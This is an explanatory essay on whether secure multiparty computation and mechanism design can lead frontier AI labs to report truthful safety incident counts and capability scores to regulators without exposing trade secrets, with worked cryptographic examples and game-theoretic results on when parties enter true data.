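# Can semi-honest secure computation let AI labs report truthful safety data without exposing trade secrets?

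## The reporting problem and the basic ideas

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing that data to one another. Cryptographers have studied it since the early 1980s, usually with examples such as people comparing salaries, bidders in an auction, or a patient checking their DNA against a medical database. MPC may also help regulators oversee artificial intelligence. The companies that develop frontier AI models (labs) know things about the dangers of those models that a regulator needs to know, but some of that knowledge is closely tied to their trade secrets. A lab that could answer a regulator's question without opening its files would have less reason to withhold the answer, though it might still answer untruthfully.

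Three imaginary labs, A, B and C, recorded 4, 7 and 13 serious safety incidents over the past quarter. Each lab also put its best model through the same test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, and the models scored 31, 44 and 62 percent. A regulator wants to know how many incidents there were across the industry and whether any model scored above 50 percent, the level at which the regulator starts to worry. Lab C would prefer to keep both of its numbers secret.

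### What safety data gives away, and to whom

Safety data covers more than these two figures. It includes evaluation results, incident counts, and facts about training data and compute (the processing power that goes into a model) that bear on a model's risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists such data for models that labs use in-house. The list includes benchmark scores, the share of internal computing that goes to these models, how long they run without a human steering them, and whether anyone has tried to fool the systems that monitor them.

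Even an incident count, seemingly the simplest item to report, depends on how "incident" is defined. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a paper on the British and American AI safety institutes, lists several undecided points, such as how much damage makes an incident and what it means for an AI system to "cause" one. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by frontier labs, says that not every near-miss or anomaly should lead to a formal report, and that overly broad mandatory reporting triggers could discourage labs from volunteering early warnings. Under a narrower definition, lab C might truthfully report 5 incidents instead of 13.

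A bare count of 13 is also not much of a trade secret. It would embarrass lab C but hardly help a competitor build a better model. The file behind the count is more sensitive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report should record about a security incident involving an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. The list includes message histories, the model's reasoning text, its memory, its tools and how its parts communicate. The paper separates the evidence a lab must log from the part it must disclose, but leaves open where the line should fall.

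How much harm a disclosure does depends on who reads it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compute figures could help competitors estimate the cost of replicating a model. Charnock and colleagues add that details about model families could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. Disclosure to the public mostly threatens a lab's reputation. Thieves and attackers want different information. *AI Model Registries* (2024) treats hardware details as a possible aid to planning attacks, and Thurnherr thinks detailed reports of break-ins at a lab could raise the risk of model theft.

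That leaves the regulator's own staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government has good information security. Regulators don't always have it. According to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025), two of America's biggest banks stopped sending information electronically to their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, after hackers had spied on more than 100 of its email accounts for over a year. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe the general problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Anyone who receives information can copy it and pass it on, and an overseer brought in to prevent this also learns the information and needs oversight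 too.

### Computing without showing

In the field's best-known puzzle, from Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth.

In one of Yao's solutions, Alice and Bob each have between one and ten million. Bob hides a random number in a list of ten, at the position that matches his fortune. Alice can read the whole list but cannot tell which entry is his. She leaves the entries unchanged up to and including the position that matches her fortune, adds one to each later entry, and sends the list back. Bob can recognise only his own entry. If it is unchanged, Alice is at least as rich as he is, and if it has gone up by one, he is richer. Bob then tells Alice the result.

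Cryptographers judge such a protocol by comparing it with an ideal trusted party, an imaginary outsider who collects everyone's data, does the calculation, and reveals only the answer. Lindell (2021) explains in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that a protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real exchange of messages than if the trusted party did the calculation.

Real outsiders fall short of this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact or anonymise non-public material about itself, and could drop out silently before approving any of it for release. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR depends on good working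 relations with them and says that this shaped the exercise.

MPC replaces the outsider with arithmetic. The most common method is secret sharing. *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, illustrates it with three organisations that want to know their average spending. The method works equally well for incident counts. In the table below, all sums keep only their last two digits, so 104 becomes 4. Lab A splits its count of 4 into three random-looking shares, keeps one, and sends one each to labs B and C. Labs B and C do the same with their own counts.

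| | True count | Share for lab A | Share for lab B | Share for lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4 | 61 | 28 | 15 |
| Lab B | 7 | 35 | 90 | 82 |
| Lab C | 13 | 50 | 44 | 19 |
| Subtotal | | 46 | 62 | 16 |

Each lab adds up the shares it holds and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 124, which becomes 24, the true number of incidents. Lab B has seen only one share from lab A, 28, which is equally likely whether lab A's count is 4 or 40.

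All this works if the labs do as they should. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but keeps every message it sees and tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending shares that do not add up, announcing a false subtotal or stopping partway through. Bob would be malicious if he told Alice the wrong result at the end, and Yao raised this possibility from the start. Lindell calls the semi-honest model rather weak, useful against accidental leaks but often insufficient in practice. However, it needs less computing because protection against malicious parties requires extra checks.

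The name can mislead. "Honest" refers to the steps of the protocol, and no step asks where lab C got its 13.

### Reasons to tell the truth

Cryptography limits what a party can do, but what it would want to do is the subject of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who hold private information. A set of rules is incentive-compatible if reporting the truth is each party's best choice. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats AI regulation in this way: the regulator writes the rules, and the companies are players who may misreport.

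They also state the revelation principle, a basic result of the field that goes back to work by Gibbard and Myerson in the 1970s. If a set of rules, however complicated, leads self-interested parties to a certain outcome, a simpler set can reach the same outcome by asking each party directly for its private information. Under the simpler rules, telling the truth is a best choice for each party.

An auction shows why. Two firms submit sealed bids for a licence, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. A firm that values the licence at 80 will not bid 80, because it would then gain nothing by winning. Suppose each firm does best by bidding half its value if the other does the same. Now suppose a clerk asks each firm what the licence is worth to it and bids half that amount on its behalf. A firm has no reason to lie to the clerk, who already lowers the bid as the firm would have done itself.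 The winner and the price are the same as they would be without the clerk.

The principle is of limited help with the three labs, because it carries an outcome over from one set of rules to another and cannot create an outcome that no rules would produce. If lab C is better off passing for a lab with 3 incidents under every rule the regulator can impose, then asking it for the real figure will not help. The firms in the auction must also trust the clerk to bid half and not to sell their valuations to the other side. MPC can help with that worry, because a protocol can replace the clerk and compute the agreed rule without anyone seeing the valuations, but someone must still find a rule under which lab C prefers to report its true count of 13.

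### True input, correct computation, harmless output

A regulator that receives a total from the three labs therefore needs to ask separately whether each lab entered true data, whether the labs computed the total correctly, and what the total itself reveals. A problem can arise with any one of these even if the other two are fine.

Suppose lab C enters 3 instead of 13 and then follows every step. The protocol outputs 14, which is the correct sum of the inputs but 10 below the true total, and nobody learns anything beyond that sum. Lindell makes the same point with two people who compare salaries, one of whom enters the largest possible figure and then follows the protocol. A stronger protocol would not help. Yao observed in 1982 that no protocol can stop Alice from acting as if she had a different fortune, and that the most a protocol can do is make this her only way to cheat. The ICO therefore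 tells users of MPC to check their inputs by other means, such as contracts, tests for implausible values and careful review of the result. A test for implausible values would catch a count of 40,000 but not lab C's 3.

Lab C could also enter its 13 truthfully but withhold its subtotal until the others have announced 46 and 62. If it then announces 7 instead of 16, the total comes out as 15. The inputs are true and the published figure exposes no lab, but the sum is wrong and only lab C knows it. This is malicious behaviour in the technical sense. The semi-honest model assumes that parties don't do this, whereas a protocol built to withstand malicious parties would deal with it.

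In the remaining case, everyone reports truthfully and follows the steps, and the regulator publishes a total of 24. Labs A and B can pool their counts of 4 and 7 and subtract them from the total to learn that lab C had 13 incidents. If there were only two labs, each could work out the other's count alone. MPC protects the computation but does not reduce what its result reveals, which Lindell lists among the points that people often misunderstand. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a more devious version, in which someone files carefully crafted reports and combines them with the published aggregates to infer a competitor's incident.

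Bluemke and colleagues make similar distinctions, with separate terms for verifying inputs, verifying the processing and keeping outputs from revealing too much. Their input verification can establish that a figure came from lab C or that it dates from the right quarter, but a false figure can pass both checks.

The test scores show another difficulty with outputs. The labs could compute only whether any model has passed 50 percent. The answer is yes, which reveals very little, but the regulator would not learn which lab's model passed. A protocol can also send different results to different parties, so the regulator alone could receive the name of lab C. Competitors would then learn nothing, but lab C would be exposed to the only party that can penalise it.

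### What confidentiality might change

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) argue that the tools have matured and that owners of AI models can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. Their main example from a frontier lab is a modest trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. In the deployments they describe, the owner could also approve or refuse every question researchers asked, so they want legislation as a backstop.

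There is some reason to think that fear of exposure keeps firms from reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about intellectual property have led to under-reporting, and contrast this with the European Union's rules for aviation incidents, which require de-identified reports. But the aviation rules also promise not to punish the person who reports, so it is hard to know how much of their success is due to confidentiality.

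Lab C has a trade secret to protect and a bad number to hide, and confidentiality addresses only the first. Charnock and colleagues concede that keeping a report from the public spares a lab embarrassment but cannot stop the regulator from finding its practices inadequate, and that a lab could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, because labs' published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later turn out to be false. That argument is weaker for MPC, which need not leave a record of each lab's entry. If lab C enters 3 instead of 13, only the total of 14 goes on record. An inspector who finds the 13 a year later will have nothing to compare it with, unless the scheme also preserves lab C's entry in some form.

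## What semi-honest protocols are proved to guarantee

MPC hides each lab's entry from everyone else, so it leaves no record of what the lab entered. Cryptographers can prove how well it hides the entries. These proofs are strong, but they depend on assumptions about how the parties behave and cover less than the word "secure" suggests. For a protocol that adds up incident counts, the whole proof is simple enough for a reader to check by hand.

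### The sum, share by share

In the next quarter, labs A, B and C record 12, 5 and 9 serious incidents and add them up by the same method as before. Lab A picks the shares 73 and 58 at random, and its third share has to be 81 for the sum of its shares to end in 12.

| | True count | Share for lab A | Share for lab B | Share for lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 12 | 73 | 58 | 81 |
| Lab B | 5 | 39 | 20 | 46 |
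| Lab C | 9 | 94 | 67 | 48 |
| Subtotal | | 6 | 45 | 75 |

The subtotals give the correct total, 26. By this point lab B has seen 58 from lab A, 67 from lab C, and the other two subtotals, 6 and 75. It also knows its own count and the random numbers it picked.

The protocol teaches lab B nothing about lab A's 12 that it could not work out from its own 5 and the total of 26. If lab B had stayed out of the protocol and been told only the total, it could have made up a record of the protocol itself. It could write down its own shares, 39, 20 and 46, then invent a share of 11 from lab A and 83 from lab C, which makes its own subtotal 14. It could then invent a subtotal of 52 for lab A, and lab C's would have to be 60 for the total to come out at 26. This fake record is exactly as likely as the real one, so seeing the real one gives lab B no extra information.

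Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on proofs of this kind, gives the general definition. Two parties hold private inputs x and y, and the first is supposed to learn f(x, y). Its view consists of x, its random choices and every message it receives. The protocol protects the second party's input if there is an efficient program S, known as a simulator, such that for every x and y

S(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y)

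The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the simulator's fakes from real records with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The same must hold with the parties swapped, and the protocol must produce the correct f(x, y) except with negligible probability. In the sum example, the fakes and the real records have exactly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not help lab B tell them apart.

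The definition needs a small change when the output is random. Suppose a regulator wants to draw one of a lab's incident files at random for a surprise inspection, without the lab knowing which. In an insecure protocol, the regulator draws file 8 and tells the lab. The lab sees only a random number, which a simulator can easily produce, so the protocol passes the test above. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, uses a similar example to show that the test must cover the simulated view and the other party's output together. The protocol then fails, because a simulator that doesn't know the regulator drew file 8 will seldom produce 8.

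### From sums to any function

Addition is easy because each lab can add up its shares without talking to anyone. Most other questions also need multiplication. Suppose labs A and B want to know whether both have found a certain flaw in their models. Each writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the product is 1 only if both have found it.

Goldreich's protocol for this works with single bits, added so that 1 + 1 = 0. If both answers are yes, each lab starts with a 1. Lab A splits its 1 into a 0, which it keeps, and a 1, which it sends to lab B. Lab B splits its 1 into a 0, which it keeps, and a 1, which it sends to lab A. The labs want the product (0 + 1) × (1 + 0), but each knows only some of these numbers.

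Lab A now picks a random bit, say 1, as its own share of the answer. It works out what lab B's share would have to be for each pair of bits that lab B might be using in the calculation:

| Lab B's pair | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B's share of the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lab B has the pair 1, 0 and needs the third entry, which is 0. The shares add up to 1 + 0 = 1, so both labs have found the flaw. Lab B must not see the other entries, because they would reveal lab A's bits, and lab A must not learn which entry lab B took.

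A tool called oblivious transfer makes this possible. In the version that Lindell explains, the receiver chooses between two messages and sends the sender two numbers, each posing a mathematical puzzle that the sender can solve. The receiver created one of the numbers by starting with the solution to its puzzle, so it knows that solution but not the other. The sender uses each solution to mask one of the messages, and the receiver can unmask only the one it chose. The two numbers look equally random to the sender. A choice among four messages works similarly.

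Any computation on a fixed amount of data can be written as additions and multiplications of bits. The parties can therefore compute it step by step, holding shares of every intermediate result and revealing only the final one. Goldreich proves that this works for any function, provided that trapdoor permutations exist. These permutations are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key.

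Garbled circuits, which go back to Yao's work in the 1980s, do the same job for two parties with far fewer rounds of messages. Lab A writes the computation as a circuit of simple gates connected by wires. For each wire, it picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible input combinations at a gate, it encrypts the correct output key under the matching pair of input keys, then shuffles the four encrypted entries. It sends the encrypted entries for every gate to lab B, along with the keys for its own input. Lab B gets the keys for its input by oblivious transfer. Since lab B has only one key per wire, it can decrypt only one of the four entries at each gate. This gives it a key for the next wire but doesn't tell it whether that key means 0 or 1. Lab A reveals what the keys mean only for the final output wires.

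The semi-honest assumption matters more in the oblivious transfer above than in the sum. A lab that announces a false subtotal makes the total wrong, but learns no more about the other counts than it would have learned from the true total. In the oblivious transfer, a receiver can build both numbers backwards and read both messages, and Lindell notes that the sender cannot detect this. A competitor that departs from the steps can therefore read the data that the protocol was supposed to hide.

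### Collusion, cheating and walking away

Labs B and C can pool their counts and subtract them from the total to get lab A's 12, as with any sum, so they learn nothing more by comparing their shares.

For functions that involve multiplication, there are limits on how many parties may collude. *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013), a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reviews the main results. All of them assume that each pair of parties has a private line. Some also require a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to receive the same message, or assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

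| Colluding parties | Further conditions | How many may collude | With three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | None | Fewer than half | 1 |
| Semi-honest | Hard mathematical problems | All but one | 2 |
| Malicious | None | Fewer than a third | 0 |
| Malicious | Broadcast channel | Fewer than half | 1 |
| Malicious | Hard mathematical problems, and parties may abort | All but one | 2 |

The limits that need no further conditions come from a 1988 protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2022) gave the first complete published proof of that protocol. Goldreich wrote his manuscript because the first general results, more than ten years earlier, had also appeared without full proofs.

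The limit of one half comes from a different way of making shares. Lab A hides its 12 on a straight line with a random slope, such as 12 + 3x, and gives the three labs the points 15, 18 and 21, one each. Any two labs can draw the line and read off the 12 at x = 0, but a single point is consistent with any value there. (The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps round, as the sum does.) To multiply two hidden numbers, each lab multiplies the two values it holds, one from each line. The results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to fix, so three labs are just enough. To guard against two curious labs, they would have to hide their numbers on parabolas, and the product of two parabolas takes five points to fix. In general, protection against t curious parties needs at least 2t + 1 parties.

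Guarantees are weaker when labs can lie. Three labs without a broadcast channel cannot fully protect against even one malicious lab. If lab A tells lab B one thing and lab C another, B and C can compare what they heard, but B cannot tell whether A told them different things or C is lying about what A said.

The last row of the table avoids the limit by guaranteeing only security with abort, which lets a malicious party see its result and then stop the protocol before the others get theirs. Lab C could learn that the total is 26 and pull out before the regulator receives it. Flood and colleagues consider this fairly benign, because mechanisms outside the protocol can often deal with it. For instance, a regulator might fine any lab that drops out. It might also arrange to be the only party that receives the total, so a lab would have to decide whether to stop without seeing it.

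In the 1980s, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a general method for converting any semi-honest protocol into one that forces malicious parties to follow the steps. Goldreich describes it in three phases. First, each lab sends the others a commitment to its input, a cryptographic value that fixes the input without revealing it. Next, the labs generate their random numbers jointly. Each lab commits to some random bits, the others reply with bits of their own, and the lab has to use the sum of the two, so it can't choose numbers that suit it. Finally, the labs run the original protocol, attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each message. The proof shows that the message follows correctly from the lab's committed input, the joint random numbers and the messages so far, and it reveals nothing else about the lab's hidden data.

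If lab A should announce a subtotal of 6 but announces 96, it cannot produce a valid proof, and the others stop. The receiver who wanted to read both messages in the oblivious transfer would fail in the same way. Goldreich sees the general construction as showing what is possible and does not recommend it for practical use.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposes a model between semi-honest and malicious security. The motivating case is companies that would cheat if they could get away with it but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. The paper's protocols guarantee that the honest party will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor, but an undetected attempt can still succeed.

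For two parties they use garbled circuits. Lab A sends three circuits instead of one. Lab B picks two at random, has lab A open them, checks them, and uses the third. If lab A has tampered with one, lab B finds out two times in three. Lab A could also tamper with the keys that lab B collects by oblivious transfer, so that lab B's computation fails only if a particular bit of its input is 1. Lab A would then learn that bit by watching whether the computation fails. To prevent this, lab B splits each input bit into several random pieces. With ℓ circuits and m pieces per bit, the deterrence factor is

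(1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Using three circuits and three pieces gives a 1/2 chance of catching a cheating party, and using ten of each raises it to about 9/10. Even with ten of each, the protocol takes little computation compared with full protection against malicious parties. But a cheating party that isn't caught may see the other party's data or distort the result.

### Entering 2 instead of 12

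The shares also show why nobody notices a false count. If lab A enters 2 instead of 12 and still picks 73 and 58 as its first two shares, its third share becomes 71 instead of 81. Lab C's subtotal then falls from 75 to 65, and the total falls from 26 to 16.

Labs B and C see exactly what they would have seen if lab A had really had 2 incidents. Lab C has no reason to be suspicious of 71, because 71 is as likely as 81 whatever lab A's count is. The security proof holds for every possible input, including 2, so lab B's simulator works as before, with 16 in place of 26.

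Lindell points out that semi-honest parties use "the actual inputs written on their input tapes". The input tape is where the formal model places a party's data before the protocol begins. Strictly speaking, then, if lab A's tape reads 12 and it enters 2, it is not semi-honest. But the model doesn't govern how the data gets onto the tape. If lab A's managers reclassify ten serious incidents as minor the week before the protocol runs, the tape reads 2 and lab A is semi-honest when it enters 2. Lab A sends the same messages in both cases, so the distinction doesn't help the regulator.

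Malicious security doesn't stop a lab from reporting false data, because its definition permits false inputs. The definition, as Lindell describes it, requires a protocol to be as secure as an ideal setting in which the parties send their inputs to a trusted party. In that setting, a malicious party may send its real input, another input of the same length, or nothing. Goldreich lists three things that no protocol can prevent parties from doing: refusing to take part, replacing their input, and quitting early. If the labs use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, lab A can commit to the false input 2 and give valid proofs that it knows the committed number and that each of its messages follows from it.

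Malicious security ensures that lab A chooses its false input without seeing the other labs' inputs. Lab A therefore cannot wait to see that lab B entered 5 and then enter 4 to look slightly better. But a lab that only wants to report a low number doesn't need to see the other inputs.

Covert security doesn't catch false inputs either. Aumann and Lindell define cheating as achieving something that would be impossible with an ideal trusted party. A lab could enter a false count of 2 even with a trusted party, so that doesn't count as cheating. With ten garbled circuits, lab B has about a 90 percent chance of catching a tampered circuit, but no chance of catching a false count.

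Goldreich allows one exception in a footnote. If the other parties can verify a party's input, a protocol can make that party either use its correct input or stay out. The means of verification, such as signed records, must come from outside the protocol.

Flood and colleagues also list false inputs first among the problems that secure computation does not prevent, followed by outputs that reveal more than anyone intended. Collusion can make both problems worse, since several parties can agree on false inputs and then pool what they learn.

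Flood and colleagues also point out that someone has to write the entire task as a computer program, and some tasks, such as an auditor's, call for a lot of human judgement. They suggest that in such cases the protocol could do only part of the work. This matters for safety data because, with incident counts, that part is small. The program adds 12, 5 and 9 after people at each lab have decided which events were serious.

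### One lab and one regulator

A regulator often wants a figure from a single lab. Let x be the lab's incident file and f(x) the number of serious incidents in it. The regulator has no private data of its own. In the simplest protocol, the lab computes f(x) itself and emails it to the regulator.

This protocol fully satisfies the semi-honest definition. The regulator's view is one message, f(x), which is also its output, so the simulator can produce the view by copying the output it is given. The lab receives no messages, so its view contains nothing beyond its own file. The answer is correct because a semi-honest lab computes f(x) as instructed. No MPC protocol can do better by this standard, so for a single lab, MPC offers no advantage over an email. Lindell similarly remarks that in a zero-knowledge proof, if everyone is semi-honest, the prover can just declare that the statement is true.

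For a simple count, the argument also extends to malicious security. A malicious lab can email any number, but it could also make an ideal trusted party report any number by submitting an invented file with that many incidents. As long as the regulator rejects impossible answers, the email allows no more harm than the trusted party would. Cryptography starts to matter when it is hard to invent a file that produces the desired answer, or when the regulator can tie the file to something outside the lab's control.

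MPC is also useful for combining data from several labs. Suppose labs A, B and C have counts of 12, 5 and 9, and the regulator is supposed to learn only the total, 26. Emailing the counts to the regulator would not meet the definition, because no simulator can reconstruct them from the total alone. But if the law entitles the regulator to each lab's count, emails are again enough, and the regulator can add up the counts and publish the total. MPC is worth using only if the labs want to hide their counts from the regulator as well, perhaps because they fear leaks.

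The other useful case is a regulator with a secret of its own, such as a set of test questions. Let x now be a model and q the questions, so that f(x, q) is the model's score. The lab could train the model on the questions if the regulator sent them over. If the lab sends the model instead, the regulator gets its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. MPC can compute the score without either side sending its secret to the other. The lab could still give a false input by entering a safer model than the one it actually uses. Flood and colleagues describe a similar proposal for finance, by Abbe and colleagues, in which institutions enter their portfolios and the supervisor enters its choice of summary statistics. If the protocol also hides that choice, the institutions cannot know in advance which statistics to make look better.

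### Is a lab under scrutiny semi-honest?

Cryptographers see practical uses for the semi-honest model. Flood and colleagues consider it reasonable for parties that basically trust each other but are not allowed to share their data, such as government bodies bound by secrecy laws. They also accept it where software audits or similar controls make it infeasible to alter the program. Goldreich adds that changing a program embedded in a complex application may be harder than copying the messages that pass through it.

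A frontier lab has no such bond of trust with the other parties, because it competes with the other labs and the regulator can penalise it. The lab also employs many skilled programmers who run their own machines, so Goldreich's practical obstacle would not stop them for long. Aumann and Lindell think that nobody can assume honest behaviour in many business settings, and AI seems unlikely to be an exception.

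Audited software is more promising. The regulator could supply the program, check how lab A installed it, and have good reason to believe that the subtotal of 6 was computed correctly. But the program would still use whatever count someone at the lab typed in.

The regulator could also have three public bodies do the computation instead of the labs. Each lab would split its count into three shares and send one to each body. Each body would add the shares it received and announce the subtotal. The semi-honest assumption would then apply to the public bodies, where it is much easier to defend, and no lab could tamper with the addition. Two of the bodies could not work out any lab's count even if they pooled their shares. Lab A would only have to split its count of 12 into shares, but it could still split 2 instead.

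## When self-interested parties enter true data

Cryptography cannot stop lab A from entering 2 incidents instead of 12, but lab A may still have a reason to enter 12. It may want the answer itself, perhaps to find out whether its models are unusually dangerous for the industry, and if it enters false data it gets a false answer. For some questions that is enough to keep every lab truthful, but for others a lab can lie and still work out the true answer.

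Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out which yes-or-no questions lead self-interested parties to enter true data. In their model, each party holds one bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and reports it to a trusted centre, truthfully or not. The centre applies a publicly known function to the reported bits and announces the result to everyone. Each party then decides what to believe, given the announcement and its own true bit.

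Each party mainly wants to get the correct answer, but it would also prefer that the others get a wrong one, a preference Shoham and Tennenholtz call exclusivity. Correctness always takes priority, so no party will accept even a small risk of being wrong to mislead the others. Their example is biologists who have each decoded a different part of a genome. Each wants the whole sequence in order to publish it and, secondarily, wants to be the only author.

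In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, each party reports its input to a centre, which computes a function of the inputs and announces the result. The function is non-cooperatively computable (NCC) if telling the truth and believing the announcement is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by deviating while the others tell the truth. The centre is equivalent to the ideal trusted party, and MPC could replace it. The model describes abstract agents, so applying its results to AI labs is an inference.

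### Lies that cost nothing

Suppose three labs want to know whether any of their models has crossed the danger threshold of 50 percent. Lab C's model has, so lab C already knows the answer is yes and loses nothing by entering no. If labs A and B truthfully enter no, the centre announces no, which falsely reassures them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a function dominated, meaning that one party has an input that fixes the answer whatever the others enter, while its other input does not always produce that answer. Lab A, which has not crossed, lacks this freedom because if it falsely entered yes, it would get yes every time and learn nothing about the others. Only labs that have crossed therefore have a reason to lie, and theirs are the reports a regulator needs most.

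Asking for the highest test score has the same flaw. Suppose the labs' scores are 31, 44 and 62, and lab C, which scored 62, enters 30. All the labs receive 44 as the highest score, but lab C knows the correct answer is 62 because its own score is higher than 44. Any lab can understate its score by any amount and still work out the true highest score this way.

A lab can also lie and still learn the true answer. Suppose the labs compute whether an odd number of them have crossed a threshold. If one lab enters the opposite of the truth, the announced answer is always wrong, so that lab can flip it to get the right one. A function that allows this is called reversible. Nobody needs to know whether the number is odd, but sums are reversible too. If lab A enters 2 incidents instead of 12, the labs receive a total of 16 instead of 26, and lab A adds the missing 10 back. An average is also reversible,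 because lab A knows how much its lie changed the result.

Compare the question of whether most of the three labs have crossed. Lab A has crossed but enters no:

| Labs B and C | True answer | Announced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has crossed | No | No |
| One has crossed | Yes | No |
| Both have crossed | Yes | Yes |

If lab A has crossed but enters no, and the result is no, it cannot tell whether the true answer is yes or no. A lab that has not crossed but enters yes has the same problem when the result is yes. Since each lab wants the right answer more than it wants to mislead the others, neither will lie.

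The general theorem assumes that the inputs are independent, so that one party's bit carries no information about another's, and that every combination of bits is possible. Under those conditions, a yes-or-no function is NCC exactly when it is neither dominated nor reversible.

The two lies above prove half of this result, because a function that allows either one gives some party a reason to lie. The other half follows from what a liar can do with the centre's answer: accept it, reverse it, or conclude yes or no regardless of it. If accepting it is always right, the liar's bit never affects the result and the lie misleads nobody. If reversing it is always right, the function is reversible. If a fixed conclusion is always right, the liar's true bit settles the answer, so the function is dominated. When the function is neither reversible nor dominated, and the party's bit can affect the result,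 each of these options is sometimes wrong, so the party does better to tell the truth.

A regulator could use this to choose its questions. "Have at least two labs crossed?" passes for any number of labs above two, although it differs by only one lab from "Has any lab crossed?", which fails. For scores, Shoham and Tennenholtz report that the median and the other middle ranks pass, while the highest and lowest fail. If lab C enters 30 instead of its true score of 62, it gets a median of 31, the lower of its rivals' scores, and doesn't learn the true median, 44. But a regulator worried about the most dangerous model wants the highest score, and by the revelation principle, no other series of questions would make that function pass.

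### Secrets that matter more than the answer

A lab may care more about keeping its own position from rivals than about learning the industry's. In *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two motives to the model, privacy (the wish to keep others from discovering one's own input) and voyeurism (the wish to discover theirs). They then consider all 24 rankings of the four motives, again for independent bits.

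If the parties put correctness first, the original theorem still holds. If they rank privacy above correctness, and both above exclusivity, the function must also never let a party deduce another party's input with certainty from its own input and the answer.

Majority among three fails this test. If lab A has not crossed and hears yes, both of the others must have crossed. Lab B, if it has crossed and cares most about keeping that quiet, will enter no. Majority among five passes, as the four possible cases show:

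| Lab A | Answer | How many of the other four have crossed | Chance that lab B has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not crossed | No | 0, 1 or 2 | 36% |
| Has not crossed | Yes | 3 or 4 | 80% |
| Has crossed | No | 0 or 1 | 20% |
| Has crossed | Yes | 2, 3 or 4 | 64% |

In every row, lab B could be on either side of the threshold. The last column assumes that, before anyone heard the answer, each lab was as likely to have crossed it as not. It shows why counting a secret as exposed only when rivals are certain is a lenient standard, since a lab whose rivals are 80 percent sure that it has a dangerous model will not feel that it has kept its secret.

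McGrew and colleagues also consider parties who object to any such shift in the odds. Majority among five then fails, because either answer moves the odds on lab B's input away from 50 percent. Some functions still work, including one that tests whether 1, 2, 4 or 5 of seven parties hold a 0, when each party is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. That particular function seems unlikely to be useful to a regulator.

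The information a result reveals can therefore affect whether labs enter true data. If the result itself reveals something lab B wants to hide, lab B has a reason to falsify its entry.

A lab may also enter false data if it cares more about learning its rivals' inputs (voyeurism) than about learning the correct result. It will then enter whichever bit is more likely to reveal those inputs. Suppose each of three labs has a one in ten chance of having crossed the threshold, and the computation reports whether most have. If a lab enters yes, there is an 81 percent chance that the result is no, which tells the lab that neither rival has crossed. If it enters no, there is a 1 percent chance that the result is yes, which tells it that both have. A sufficiently curious lab would therefore enter yes even if its own model had not crossed the threshold.

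If the parties care more about exclusivity than correctness, no function gives them all a reason to enter true data. Every party's bit affects the answer at least some of the time, so a lie sometimes misleads the others and the truth never does. A party that mostly wants the others to be wrong therefore does better by lying.

### Paying for true entries

Payments can lead parties to enter true data for some questions where they otherwise would not. In another version of Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the centre pays each party an amount that depends on what everyone entered. The parties weigh this money against getting the right answer, and they care more about both than about misleading the others.

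Suppose three labs want to know whether any of them has crossed, and each has an independent one in ten chance of having done so. The right answer is worth 1 to each lab, and the centre pays a small bonus for entering yes. Lab C, which has crossed, already knows the answer, so it tells the truth and takes the bonus. Lab A, which has not crossed, could enter yes falsely to get the bonus, but the result would then always be yes, and it would have to guess about the others. Its best guess is that neither has crossed, which is wrong 19 percent of the time, so a bonus below 0.19 is too small to make lying worthwhile.

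When the parties' inputs are independent, payments can get them to enter true data for every function except reversible ones. With a reversible function, a party can always recover the true answer, even after lying, so it will enter whichever bit pays more. If both pay the same, it will lie to mislead the others.

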